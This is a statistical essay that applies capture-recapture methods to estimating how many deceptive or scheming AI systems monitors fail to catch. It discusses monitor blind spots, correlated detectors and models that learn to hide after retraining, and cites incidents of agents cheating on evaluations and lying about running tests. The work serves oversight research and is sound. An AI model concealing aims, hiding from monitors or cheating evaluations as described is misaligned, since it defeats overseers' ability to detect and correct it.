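# Capture-recapture estimates of hidden deceivers when catchability is unequal and changes

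## How capture-recapture estimates the number never caught

Capture-recapture is a family of statistical methods for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. Researchers catch some of its members, mark them and let them go, then catch again. They estimate how many members they have never caught from the share of marked individuals in the later catches. Biologists have long used the methods on fish, birds and small mammals, and epidemiologists apply them to overlapping lists of patients. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions their use in counting the faults in a large codebase and the academic articles on a topic.

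AI developers and outside testers face the same kind of question. They have caught some AI systems deceiving the people who oversee them, but they don't know how many they have missed.

### Caught cases and all cases

Scheming is an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers do not want, while it appears to comply. An agent that openly ignores an instruction is misbehaving but not scheming, because it hides nothing. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, and calls behaviour "scheming-related" when, for instance, it has the unwanted aim without the concealment. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, has a stricter definition. Its annotators' guide requires a long-term goal of self-protection or of gaining power, plus deliberate hiding. The choice of definition therefore changes the population being estimated. For example,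 a coding agent that lies about having run its tests, just to finish the job, is a schemer under the first definition but probably not under *SchemeArena*'s.

Detected cases are an unknown fraction of all cases. An occasion is one round of trapping, or one detector's pass over the population. An individual's catchability, p, is the probability that it is caught on a given occasion. If everyone has the same p, the expected catch on one occasion is the population size times p. Fifty detected schemers could therefore be nearly all the schemers, if p is close to 1, or one per cent of 5,000, if p is 0.01.

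A rising count has the same ambiguity. Shaffer Shane and his co-authors searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI conversations. They found 698 distinct scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising from 65 to 319. Posts that passed their first, loose screening grew only 1.7-fold over the same months, so more discussion of scheming is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But users may also have become better at noticing scheming, and we can't separate more incidents from a higher p using these counts.

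Catalogues of serious cases also omit the best-hidden ones. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The agents took no effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence in any of these incidents, but a catalogue of caught agents would look much the same whether or not better concealed ones existed. METR notes that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise treats its automated monitor's counts of attempted cheating as lower bounds in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI estimated how often the monitor misses a case, but it used examples that people had already identified by hand. The miss rate for cheating that no person has spotted could be quite different.

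### The two-catch estimate

Capture-recapture gets at p by using one catch to test another. Suppose a first occasion catches n₁ individuals, and the researchers mark and release them all. A second occasion catches n₂, of which m₂ already carry a mark. If the second catch is a fair sample of the population, the marked share of the catch should be close to the marked share of the population:

m₂ / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

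Everything here is known except N, the population size. Solving for it gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m₂

Suppose two detectors check the same set of AI agents, one by reading the agents' written reasoning and the other by reading logs of their actions. The first catches 40 schemers. The second catches 30, including 12 that the first also caught. The estimated total number of schemers is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the detectors have caught 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different schemers, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither has caught.

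The same calculation can be treated as a test of the first detector, with the 30 schemers the second detector found as the known cases. The first detector had found 12 of those 30, a hit rate of 40 per cent. It found 40 schemers in all, so if those are 40 per cent of the total, the total is 100. Swapping the detectors gives the same result, because the second found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 per cent, and 30 divided by 0.3 is 100.

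The number of missing schemers can't be estimated without the overlap, because totals of 40 and 30 with no record of who is in both would fit a population of 40 or of 4,000. Quality engineers face the same problem when two inspectors check the same goods, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) treats capture-recapture as the method to use when the inspectors know which defects they both found. A small overlap also makes the estimate imprecise. The estimate would be 120 with 10 agents in common and 80 with 15. The usual large-sample variance, n₁n₂(n₁ − m₂)(n₂ − m₂)/m₂³, is 350 here, which gives a standard error of about 19. The statistician Rachel Fewster recommends an asymmetric interval and gives its formula in *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture*. Here, its 95 per cent range is about 70 to 144, which accounts only for chance in who was caught.

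### What the estimate takes for granted

The standard reference on populations of this kind is a monograph by four wildlife statisticians, Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978), in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*. With independence written out separately, their assumptions for the simplest case are these:

1. The population is closed: nobody joins or leaves it unrecorded during the study.
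2. Individuals keep their marks, and observers read and record the marks correctly.
3. Occasions are independent: a catch on one does not alter the chance of a catch on another.
4. Every individual has the same catchability, and it stays constant.

Closure means that the population has no unrecorded changes during the study. It still holds if a developer withdraws a caught model and notes the date, but not if the developer quietly replaces half its agents between the two passes. When individuals both arrive and leave during a study, the estimate is too high on average, whether compared with the population at the start or at the end. Closure is hard to check because, as Otis and colleagues point out, an animal that becomes uncatchable looks the same as one that has died or moved away. Similarly, if a model is caught once, retrained and never caught again, the record does not show whether retraining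 stopped its scheming or taught it to hide.

Recaptures are harder to recognise in software than in animals with numbered ear tags. If the analysts in the example fail to recognise 3 of the 12 agents common to both detectors, the estimate rises from 100 to 133, although the number of schemers has not changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues faced a similar matching problem when they reduced 895 reports to 698 incidents, partly by comparing the wording of posts. They acknowledge that their procedure can leave duplicates unmerged or merge separate incidents.

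*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs an episode that shows how badly marks can fail. In May and June 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages into a public German wiki. They used 3,103 names, and almost every edit came from a different network address. Lütje found a better mark by accident. The test environment had given each run of the evaluation a made-up calendar date, which agents often put in their names, and 332 different dates appeared. If n runs each draw a date at random from 365, the expected number of different dates is 365 × (1 − (364/365)ⁿ), which equals 332 when n is about 876. Other ways of reconstructing the runs give roughly 800 to 1,400. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a population estimate for AI agents, but it rests on repeated dates rather than recaptures, and it counts evaluation runs, not schemers.

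An analyst also has to decide what counts as an individual. One model can run as thousands of copies at once, all sharing whatever disposition to scheme the model has. Fewster lists independence between the capture histories of different animals among the design assumptions, and copies of one model can hardly be treated as independent. The analyst could count models, runs, or incidents, but has to use the same unit in both catches.

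The third assumption fails whenever one detector's findings lead the other to look in the same place. In disease surveillance, where the occasions are often lists of patients, *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives the condition that capture in one survey must not change the probability of capture in the other. Published records of AI misbehaviour fit this condition poorly. METR took 21 of its 44 incidents from documents that the developer Anthropic had published about its own models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. An incident that appears in both METR's catalogue and Anthropic's documents has been copied, so counting it as a recapture would wrongly lower the estimate. Two monitors built on the same underlying model may have a milder version of the problem, since they are likely to notice and miss the same signs.

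The estimate also assumes that everything caught belongs to the population being counted. Trappers rarely have to worry about this, since they can see that they have caught a vole, but it matters a great deal for AI because an agent that a monitor has flagged may only have made a mistake. Suppose 10 of the second detector's 30 catches were false alarms, and the first detector had flagged none of those 10. Removing them reduces the second catch to 20 and the estimate from 100 to 67.

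The remaining assumption is equal and constant catchability. The Lincoln-Petersen estimator needs only part of this. On each occasion, every schemer must have the same chance of being caught, whichever schemer it is and whatever has happened to it before. That chance can differ between occasions, as it does in the example, where the two detectors have hit rates of 40 and 30 per cent. Otis and his co-authors thought that most field studies break the assumption of equal chances within an occasion, and they wrote the monograph mainly to relax it.

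### Capture histories and the eight models

Two occasions don't provide enough data to check the assumptions. The example has three counts (28 schemers caught only by the first detector, 18 only by the second, and 12 by both) and three unknowns (N and the two hit rates), so the model fits perfectly whether or not the assumptions hold. More occasions allow some checks, and Otis and his colleagues suggest five or more.

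Each individual's record is then a string of zeros and ones, called its capture history. Over five occasions, an individual caught only on the third and fifth has the history 00101. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible histories, and the data can contain 31 of them, all except 00000, which belongs to everyone never caught.

For many purposes it is enough to know how many times each individual was caught. The capture frequencies are f₁, the number of individuals caught exactly once, f₂, the number caught exactly twice, and so on. The unknown is f₀, the number never caught. The population size is f₀ plus the number of individuals in the record.

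The number of individuals never caught (f₀) can be estimated from the numbers caught once (f₁) and twice (f₂). Suppose that over five occasions about 41 individuals are caught once, 20 or 21 twice, 5 three times, and perhaps one four times. If everyone has the same constant probability p of being caught on each occasion, the expected ratio of f₂ to f₁ is 2p/(1 − p). The observed ratio is about one half, so p is about 0.2. The expected ratio of f₀ to f₁ is (1 − p)/(5p), which is 0.8 when p = 0.2. So f₀ is about 0.8 × 41, or 33, and the population is about 100. The step from f₁ to f₀ is the least secure because it assumes that the never-caught have the same p as the caught, which can't be checked from a record that contains only the caught.

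Otis and his colleagues distinguished three ways p can vary: with the occasion (t, for time), with the individual's earlier capture (b, for behaviour), and from one individual to another (h, for heterogeneity). Each can be present or absent, which gives eight models.

| Model | Catchability depends on | Estimator in the 1978 monograph |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | nothing; one p throughout | maximum likelihood |
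| Mt | the occasion | maximum likelihood |
| Mb | earlier capture | maximum likelihood |
| Mh | the individual | jackknife (a weighted sum of capture frequencies) |
| Mtb | the occasion and earlier capture | none |
| Mth | the occasion and the individual | none |
| Mbh | the individual and earlier capture | maximum likelihood |
| Mtbh | all three | none |

Maximum likelihood means choosing the population size and catchabilities that make the observed record most probable. The "none" entries date from 1978, and statisticians have since fitted some of these models by adding restrictions. Without restrictions, Mtb has one more unknown than there are independent numbers in the data.

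For hidden schemers, variation over time is the least serious of the three problems. Detectors differ in quality, and a hurried pass catches fewer schemers than a careful one, but the estimate can still be accurate as long as these differences affect every schemer equally, as in the earlier example with hit rates of 40 and 30 per cent.

Individual heterogeneity, meaning that some individuals are inherently easier to catch than others, is more serious. Otis and his colleagues trace it in animals to factors such as home range, social dominance, age and sex. AI systems plausibly differ in how well they recognise a test, how much of their planning appears in their written reasoning, and how closely anyone logs their work. These differences exist before any detector has caught anyone, and they usually make the estimate too low. Fewster calls models with heterogeneity the hardest to fit and assess,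 because "we know nothing about the animals we can't catch". If the hardest systems to catch are also the most numerous, most of the population may be of the kind with the least data.

Being caught can also change catchability, though probably in a different way for models than for animals. A hare that a trap has frightened avoids traps. A developer that catches a model scheming will tend to retrain it, which might remove the unwanted aim or might only make the model better at concealing it. In the second case the model has become trap-shy, meaning its catchability has dropped from p to some lower value c, and an estimate that doesn't account for the drop will be too high.

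Of the eight models, Mbh seems to fit the problem best, since schemers may well differ from the start and also change once caught. But even Mbh assumes that each individual's p stays constant until its first capture. That may be optimistic for AI systems under continual development, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch them are weakening.

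## Why unequal catchability makes estimates too low

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 schemers, 100 are careless, and a monitor catches each of them with probability p = 0.5 on any pass. The other 900 are careful, with p = 0.02. These probabilities stay the same on every pass, as in model Mh.

The monitor should catch 50 careless schemers and 18 careful ones on its first pass, for a total of 68. A second pass should also catch 68. The overlap should contain 25 careless schemers, half of the first 50, but only 0.36 careful ones, 2 per cent of the first 18. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate from these expected counts is 68 × 68 / 25.36, or about 182. The two passes together should catch about 111 different schemers, so an analyst would think that about 70 were still uncaught, when the true number is 889.

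The first catch is a poor sample of the population, because careless schemers are a tenth of the population but almost three quarters of the catch. The second pass therefore recaptures 37 per cent of the marked schemers, and the analyst takes this to be the monitor's hit rate for all schemers, which is actually 6.8 per cent. The overlap between the two catches is large because the monitor keeps catching the easy ones, but the analyst reads it as a sign that few schemers are missing.

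### The size of the bias

The same reasoning works for any pattern of catchability. Let μ be the average of p over the population and σ its standard deviation. The expected catch on each occasion is Nμ. An individual with catchability p has a chance p² of falling into both catches, so the expected overlap is N times the average of p², which is N(μ² + σ²). Putting these into the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives

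N²μ² / N(μ² + σ²) = N / (1 + σ²/μ²) = N / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example μ is 0.068 and σ is 0.144, so CV is 2.12, and 1,000 divided by 5.48 is 182. Schwarz (2025), in *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies*, gives an equivalent formula for the relative bias, minus the variance of p divided by the average of p². It is an approximation for small samples and becomes accurate in large ones.

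Because CV² can't be negative, stable differences between individuals can only lower the estimate. A CV of 0.3 lowers it by 8 per cent, a CV of 0.8 by 39 per cent, and a CV of 1 by 50 per cent.

A more sensitive monitor doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. If every schemer becomes twice as easy to catch, the mean and standard deviation of catchability both double, so the CV stays the same and the estimate is still 182. The two passes would then catch 171 different schemers out of an estimated 182, so the search would look almost finished. Raising the catchability of the careful schemers alone, from 0.02 to 0.04, does improve the estimate, but only to 280. Schwarz points out that a group with no chance of capture drops out of the estimate altogether. If the careful schemers had no chance of capture, the estimate would be 100.

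If analysts can tell the two kinds apart after catching them, they can estimate each kind separately. This gives 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 careless schemers and 18 × 18 / 0.36 = 900 careful ones, which is correct. But the overlap of 0.36 is an average over many hypothetical studies. In about seven out of ten of them, the second pass would recapture no careful schemers, and the formula would divide by zero. The method also needs a visible trait that matches the difference in catchability, and skill at concealment is harder to record than a trait such as the developer's name.

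### Chao's lower bound

Over ten passes, the monitor should catch about 265 different schemers, 151 exactly once and 18 exactly twice. Model M0, which assumes equal catchability, would give an estimate of about 280 from these data. *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) introduced a much better method that uses only the individuals caught once or twice.

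Her argument starts from λ = tp, the number of catches an individual can expect over t occasions. When t is large and p is small, the actual number of catches roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of no catches is e^(−λ), the chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ), and the chance of exactly two is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing over the whole population gives the expected capture frequencies:

E(f₀) = Σ e^(−λ)

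E(f₁) = Σ λe^(−λ)

E(f₂) = ½ Σ λ²e^(−λ)

Each member of the population has probability λe^(−λ) of being caught exactly once, so an average over the individuals caught once should weight each member by that probability. With these weights, the average of λ is 2E(f₂)/E(f₁), and the average of 1/λ is E(f₀)/E(f₁). The monitor can estimate the first average from the counts f₁ and f₂, but the second depends on f₀, which is unknown.

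Jensen's inequality connects the two. For positive numbers, the average of the reciprocals is at least as large as the reciprocal of the average. The numbers 1 and 4, for instance, have an average of 2.5, whose reciprocal is 0.4, while their reciprocals average 0.625. So

E(f₀)/E(f₁) ≥ E(f₁)/2E(f₂)

and multiplying through by E(f₁) gives a least value for the number never caught. With the observed counts in place of the expected ones, and S for the number of different individuals caught, Chao's lower bound is

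N̂ = S + f₁²/(2f₂)

For the 1,000 schemers this is 264.5 + 151.1²/(2 × 18.2), or about 892. That is much closer to the true number than 182, but partly by luck. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to prove the bound without the Poisson approximation. The exact version multiplies the second term by (t − 1)/t, which is 0.9 for ten occasions, so the estimate falls to 829.

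Chao and Colwell show that the bound is nearly unbiased when the individuals never caught have the same average catchability as those caught once, however much the frequently caught individuals differ among themselves. The example almost meets this condition, since 150 of the 151 schemers caught once are careful. It falls short because careless schemers supply about 4 of the 18 double captures, which makes the once-caught group look easier to catch than most of its members are.

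The formula gives a lower bound when applied to the expected counts, but an estimate from a single study can be well above the true population because f₂ is in the denominator and is often small. In one of Chao's simulations, half of 400 individuals had p = 0.02 and half had p = 0.08. With five occasions, her estimates averaged 405, with a standard error of 132. She recommends at least five occasions and says the method suits populations whose members mostly have low catchability. If many individuals are caught three or more times, she treats the result as only a lower bound.

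### The jackknife

The older method for model Mh, which the 1978 monograph uses, comes from Burnham and Overton's *Estimation of the size of a closed population* (1978). They treated the individual catchabilities as a random sample from an arbitrary distribution and showed that under this model the capture frequencies contain all the information about N. Their estimator adapts the jackknife, a general technique for reducing bias by leaving out parts of the data.

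It begins with S, which is always an underestimate until the monitor has caught everybody. Leave out one occasion and S falls by the number of individuals caught on that occasion and no other. Averaged over all t choices of which occasion to omit, the fall is f₁/t. So the data show how much the last occasion's worth of effort added. To get from there to N, the jackknife needs an assumption about how the remaining shortfall shrinks as occasions accumulate. The first-order version assumes that it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, in which case the shortfall still remaining is t − 1 times the latest gain:

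N̂ = S + (t − 1)f₁/t

In the example this is 264.5 + 0.9 × 151.1, or about 400. The estimate is far too low because the real shortfall is hardly shrinking. Going from nine passes to ten reduces the number never caught from 751 to 735, a fall of 2 per cent, whereas the 1/t rule implies a fall of 10 per cent.

Higher-order estimates leave out two or more occasions at a time and allow the shortfall to follow a more complicated curve. They put more weight on f₁ and correct it with the other low counts. With ten occasions, each individual caught once counts as 1.9 in the first-order estimate and 4.5 in the fifth, according to the weights printed by Otis and colleagues. For the 1,000 schemers, the first- to fifth-order estimates are about 400, 508, 599, 672 and 729. Burnham and Overton proposed choosing among them with a series of statistical tests, moving up an order only if doing so changes the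 estimate significantly.

The jackknife has a ceiling that Chao's formula lacks, because even the fifth order can't count an individual caught once as more than 4.5. This makes it steadier but limits how large a hidden group it can find. In a later paper, *Robust Estimation of Population Size When Capture Probabilities Vary Among Animals* (1979), Burnham and Overton judged it robust to "moderate variations" in catchability. Otis and colleagues simulated a less moderate case with 400 animals, of which half had p = 0.05, a quarter 0.15 and a quarter 0.5. After five occasions the jackknife averaged 331, and its nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure only 18 per cent of the time. The method can also overestimate, and it averaged 444 for another population of 400 whose catchabilities ran from 0.2 to 0.5.

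Choosing between the two estimators partly means trading bias against noise. Rosenberg, Overton and Anthony, in *Estimation of Animal Abundance When Capture Probabilities Are Low and Heterogeneous*, simulated populations of 40 animals modelled on flying squirrels in Oregon. In the population that was hardest to catch, with an average p of about 0.07, the first-order jackknife was on average 44 per cent too low after six occasions. Chao's formula was on average 12 per cent too high, but its typical error (root mean square) was 31 animals, compared with 18 for the jackknife. The researchers preferred the low-order jackknives, with at least 12 occasions.

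Both methods have also had trials on penned rabbits and Edinburgh taxis, where researchers knew the true number.

### When the majority becomes harder to catch

Suppose the careful schemers get better at hiding, and their catchability falls from 0.02 to 0.002. There are still 900 of them, and the catchability of the 100 careless ones hasn't changed. Over ten passes, the monitor should now catch only about 18 of the careful schemers. For the whole population of 1,000, Chao's formula gives an estimate of 156, or 152 in its exact version, and the first-order jackknife gives 135.

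The table compares the expected counts for this population and two others to check whether such a large error would be visible in the data. All three populations include the same 100 careless schemers.

| Over ten passes | 900 careful, p = 0.02 | 900 careful, p = 0.002 | 100 careful, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught once | 151.1 | 18.7 | 17.7 |
| Caught twice | 18.2 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Caught three times | 12.5 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
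| Caught four times | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Caught five times or more | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| All caught | 264.5 | 117.7 | 118.2 |
| Chao's formula | 892 | 156 | 144 |
| First-order jackknife | 400 | 135 | 134 |
| True population | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

The last two columns differ by about one schemer in each of the first two rows and agree almost exactly in the rows below. A count that averages 18 will often vary by 4 in either direction from chance alone, so a researcher with only one study could not tell these populations apart, even though one is five times the size of the other.

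The analyst would notice that a second, more elusive group exists. If all the schemers had p = 0.5, about one should turn up exactly once, but nearly 19 do. The analyst couldn't tell from the counts whether the elusive group has 100 members or 900.

They do support a narrower estimate, the combined catchability of all the individuals never caught. Chao and Colwell extend a result that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, which puts this sum at about f₁/t. The sum is also the number of new individuals to expect on one more occasion. For the population in the middle column, it is about 1.9 new schemers per pass, which is very nearly correct. But 1.9 could come from 38 schemers with p = 0.05 or from more than 900 with p = 0.002. To turn the rate into a number of schemers, the analyst needs the average catchability of those never caught, and Chao's formula estimates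 it from those caught once. On average, one of these 19 is careless and has 250 times the catchability of the others, so it makes up most of their average catchability.

If the careless schemers could be removed from the record, the exact version of the formula would give the right answer. The careful schemers alone have expected counts of 17.7 caught once and 0.16 caught twice, and 0.9 × 17.7²/(2 × 0.16) comes to 882 when the counts aren't rounded, exactly the number never caught. But almost all the information about how hard they are to catch comes from those caught twice, and with an expected count of 0.16, most studies would have none.

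The usual measures of uncertainty don't reveal the error either, and here the less accurate estimate has the narrower interval. Chao's 95 per cent interval for the middle population runs from about 129 to 245, far below the true size of 1,000. The interval for the first population is much wider, from 625 to 1,356, but it contains the true size.

Estimating CV from the same data fails in the same way. Ashbridge and Goudie (2000), in *Coverage-Adjusted Estimators for Mark-Recapture in Heterogeneous Populations*, found that the performance of every Mh estimator they tested depends on the mean and the CV of catchability. They tried CVs from 0.3 to 0.8 and thought much larger values were hard to justify empirically, partly because two real data sets had estimated CVs of about 0.33. But the same formula gives a CV of 0.37 for the expected counts in the middle column, where the true value is 2.9.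 A low estimated CV can therefore come from a fairly uniform population or from one where almost everybody is too elusive to appear in the data.

### When more occasions help

Extra occasions help when they move easily caught individuals out of the low counts and produce repeat captures of those that are hard to catch. After 50 passes over the same population, each careless schemer has been caught about 25 times, and probably none has been caught only once or twice. Of the 900 careful schemers, about 82 should have been caught once and 4 twice. The exact version of Chao's formula then gives 1,000, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 480 to 2,400. Twenty passes would be enough to move the careless schemers out of the low counts, but on average only 0.7 careful schemers would be caught twice, which is too few to rely on.

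More occasions can also make it obvious that an earlier estimate was too low. Chao and Colwell give a formula for how much more sampling should be needed until nobody has been caught only once. For the ten-pass counts in the middle column, it gives about 120 further passes. But if the monitor made those passes, about 180 schemers would have exactly one capture, and the total caught would be over 300, twice the original estimate. A team that cares about a possible elusive majority therefore learns more from continuing to sample after the estimate implies that sampling is complete than from a narrower interval around the same estimate.

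The example is favorable in one respect, because it has just two sharply separated groups. Suppose instead that catchability is spread evenly down to zero. After many occasions, the numbers of individuals never caught (f₀), caught once (f₁) and caught twice (f₂) become nearly equal, so Chao's estimate of the number missing, f₁²/(2f₂), is about half of f₀. It is still only about half after twice as many occasions. The missing group does shrink, so the estimate of the total population improves, but slowly. The shortfall persists because there are always some moderately elusive individuals who are caught twice, and their captures make the most elusive ones look easier to catch than they are.

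One of Chao's simulated populations had a similar shape, with 200 individuals and values of p that averaged 0.05 and were most concentrated near zero. Her estimates averaged 193 with five occasions, 158 with seven and 152 with ten. The average was closest to 200 at five occasions only because a few runs had very few double captures and gave huge estimates. The expected counts at five occasions give an estimate of only about 155, so the method was already biased low, and adding occasions reduced the noise without correcting that bias.

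Adding occasions never reveals individuals whose catchability is zero. Running the same monitor again over the same logs doesn't help either. A deterministic monitor catches the same schemers on every run, and even a monitor with some randomness may have blind spots that don't vary between runs. New occasions have to give each schemer a fresh chance of being caught, for instance on new tasks. Collecting them takes time, and the longer a study runs, the less safe it is to assume that the population is closed.

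In long studies, high-order jackknives can overestimate a population by more than the first-order version does. In simulations by Rosenberg and colleagues, the fifth-order estimate was 10 per cent too low at six occasions and 25 per cent too high at 21, when the first-order estimate for the same population was 6 per cent too high.

### Two detectors with the same or opposite strengths

So far one monitor has made every pass. With two different detectors, each schemer has two catchabilities, p₁ and p₂, and the expected overlap is N times the average of p₁p₂. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate then tends to

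N / (1 + ρ × CV₁ × CV₂)

where CV₁ and CV₂ describe how unevenly each detector catches schemers, and ρ is the correlation between p₁ and p₂ across the population. This is a rearrangement of a general formula that Schwarz takes from earlier work on fish. When both detectors find the same schemers easy, in the same proportions, ρ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. A second detector that is uniformly half as sensitive as the first, for example, reproduces the estimate of 182 exactly. Calling it a separate detector changes nothing.

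If ρ is zero, the bias disappears, even when both detectors are very selective. It also disappears if just one of them catches every schemer with equal probability, so the two-catch estimate does not need equal catchability on both occasions. Suppose the original monitor catches its 68 schemers, and investigators then examine a random tenth of all agents so thoroughly that they find every schemer among them. They should find 100, of whom 6.8 are already marked, which gives an estimate of 68 × 100 / 6.8 = 1,000. But if careful schemers are more likely to evade the investigators as well as the monitor, the correlation returns and the estimate falls.

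Schwarz says the reason for using different methods on the two occasions is the hope that the correlation will be near zero. But different methods can make the correlation negative, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose the second detector is good at what the first is bad at, and catches half of the 900 careful schemers but only 2 per cent of the careless ones. It should catch 452. Both detectors should catch the same 1 careless schemer and 9 careful ones, so the estimate is 68 × 452 / 10, or about 3,070, which is about three times the true number. The overlap is small because each detector mainly catches a different group, but the analyst takes it as a sign of a large population that neither can reach. In a milder case in Schwarz's monograph, there are equal numbers of each sex, females are harder to catch on the first occasion and easier on the second, and the bias is around 20 per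 cent.

Two catches can't show whether the correlation is positive or negative. The two monitors in the earlier example, which caught 40 and 30 schemers with 12 in common, gave an estimate of 100. If ρ × CV₁ × CV₂ is 1, the true number is 200. If it is −0.3, the true number is 70. The data show only that there are at least 58, because the monitors caught that many different schemers.

For AI systems, a positive correlation seems the safer guess. A model that recognises when it is being observed is likely to behave well in front of both monitors, and one that hides things skilfully in its written reasoning may also hide them in its actions. The two-catch estimate would then be too low. But the two monitors could also have opposite strengths. A monitor that reads reasoning is best at catching agents that write out their plans, while a monitor that reads action logs is best at catching agents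 that act clumsily, and agents that plan at length may be the least clumsy. Anyone who wants to treat an overlap between these monitors as evidence for a minimum number of schemers would first have to check that the correlation is positive, for example by planting agents with known behaviour and recording which monitors catch each one.

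## How a response to capture changes the estimate

In the examples so far, catching a schemer has not changed how easy it is to catch again. When capture does change catchability, from p to c, it biases the estimate. Animals that learn to avoid traps make a population look too large. The direction of this error is easy to get wrong because animals that are wary from the outset make a population look too small.

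Suppose 200 schemers each have a capture probability of p = 0.3. The first pass catches and marks 60, and the second pass catches 42 of the 140 unmarked schemers. If the marked schemers have become trap-shy, with a recapture probability of c = 0.1, the second pass recaptures only 6 of them. The second pass then catches 48 in total, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 60 × 48 / 6 = 480. If they have become trap-happy, with c = 0.6, the second pass recaptures 36 and catches 78 in total, and the estimate is 60 × 78 / 36 = 130.

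Both errors come from treating the recapture rate of marked schemers as the hit rate for everyone. With c = 0.1, the second pass seems to have caught a tenth of all schemers, and 48 is a tenth of 480. It really caught 24 per cent. In general the estimate tends to

N × (p + (1 − p)p/c)

which is N when c = p. The two errors are not equally large. Trap-happiness can lower the estimate only as far as the number of different individuals caught, which is 102 here, but trap-shyness can raise it without limit as c approaches zero.

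Chao's lower bound allows for heterogeneity but not for trap-shyness. In the trap-shy example, the two passes should catch 96 schemers once and 6 twice. The exact version of her formula then gives 486, which is more than twice the true number, so it isn't a lower bound in this case.

With AI systems, c can also rise when the system's behavior hasn't changed. A developer may log a flagged model more closely than the others, which makes it easier to catch again. If retraining has also taught the model to hide, the hiding lowers c while the closer logging raises it.

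### The removal estimator

Model Mb allows for a response to capture by giving every unmarked individual the same catchability p and every marked one the same catchability c. Let S be the number of different individuals caught over t occasions and R the number of recaptures. Let A be the number of chances to recapture someone, found by adding up the marked individuals present at each occasion. Apart from a constant, the probability of the whole record is

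[N!/(N − S)! × p^S × (1 − p)^(tN − A − S)] × [c^R × (1 − c)^(A − R)]

The second bracket contains neither N nor p, so the recaptures are enough to estimate c but carry no information about the size of the population. As Otis and colleagues put it, marking an animal "removes" it from the population for the purpose of estimating N. If catchability changes again after a second or third capture, the estimate of N is unaffected because it uses only first captures.

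With two occasions the estimate is simple. Let u₁ and u₂ be the numbers of first captures on each. Their expected values are Np and N(1 − p)p, so the ratio u₂/u₁ estimates 1 − p. Dividing u₁ by the resulting estimate of p gives the removal estimator:

N̂ = u₁² / (u₁ − u₂)

In the example, the estimate is 60² / (60 − 42) = 200 for any value of c. The same formula works when trappers remove what they catch, or when a developer withdraws every model that a monitor flags.

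Ignoring the recaptures makes the removal estimate much less precise. Its large-sample standard error is about 79 here, compared with 33 for the Lincoln-Petersen estimate when capture has no effect. The removal estimate rises to 300 if the second pass finds 48 new schemers instead of 42, and falls to 150 if it finds 36.

The removal estimator also requires p to stay the same from one occasion to the next, which the Lincoln-Petersen estimator does not. Suppose there are 200 schemers and the developer improves the monitor between passes, raising p from 0.3 to 0.4. The second pass should find 56 new schemers, and the estimate becomes 60² / 4 = 900. If p instead falls to 0.2, perhaps because uncaught schemers have learned from the caught ones, the second pass should find 28 and the estimate is about 113. Changes in marked schemers don't affect the removal estimate, but it is very sensitive to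 changes in unmarked ones.

### When first captures don't fall

The formula makes sense only if u₂ is smaller than u₁. With 60 first captures on each pass it divides by zero, and with 60 followed by 66 it gives −600. For more occasions, the condition is that

Σ (t + 1 − 2j) uⱼ > 0

where uⱼ is the number of first captures on occasion j. With five occasions the weights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, so a single bad night does not matter as long as early first captures outweigh late ones. If they don't, the data show no sign that the supply of uncaught individuals is running down, and the likelihood keeps favouring larger populations. The estimate is then infinite.

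The usual likelihood method often gives an infinite estimate when catchability is low. Alunni Fegatelli and Tardella (2012), in *Improved inference on capture recapture models with behavioral effects*, simulated 1,000 studies of 100 individuals over five occasions. The method failed this way in 0.7 per cent of studies when p was 0.2 and in 19.5 per cent when p was 0.1. These failures also distort any average of the remaining studies. Otis and colleagues ran simulations with the same population size and number of occasions, and with p = 0.1. The estimates that existed averaged only 82, because the studies that would have given very large estimates had dropped out. With 400 animals, fewer studies failed and the average was 462.

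Alunni Fegatelli and Tardella prefer Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with a prior distribution for N and are always finite. These estimates also usually had smaller errors. But when the data contain little information about N, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. For p = 0.1, two priors meant to be uninformative gave 95 per cent intervals with average widths of 164 and 342.

A field example in the 1978 monograph shows that the correction for a response to capture can be large and that the data may barely support it. Trappers caught 69 different deer mice over ten nights. The estimated probability of capture was 0.09 before a mouse's first capture (p) and 0.23 afterwards (c). Model M0, which ignores this difference, would give about 78 mice, while the removal estimate is 112. The 95 per cent interval for the removal estimate runs from 50 to 174, so it includes 78 and some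 values below the number of mice caught.

### Heterogeneity and trap-shyness together

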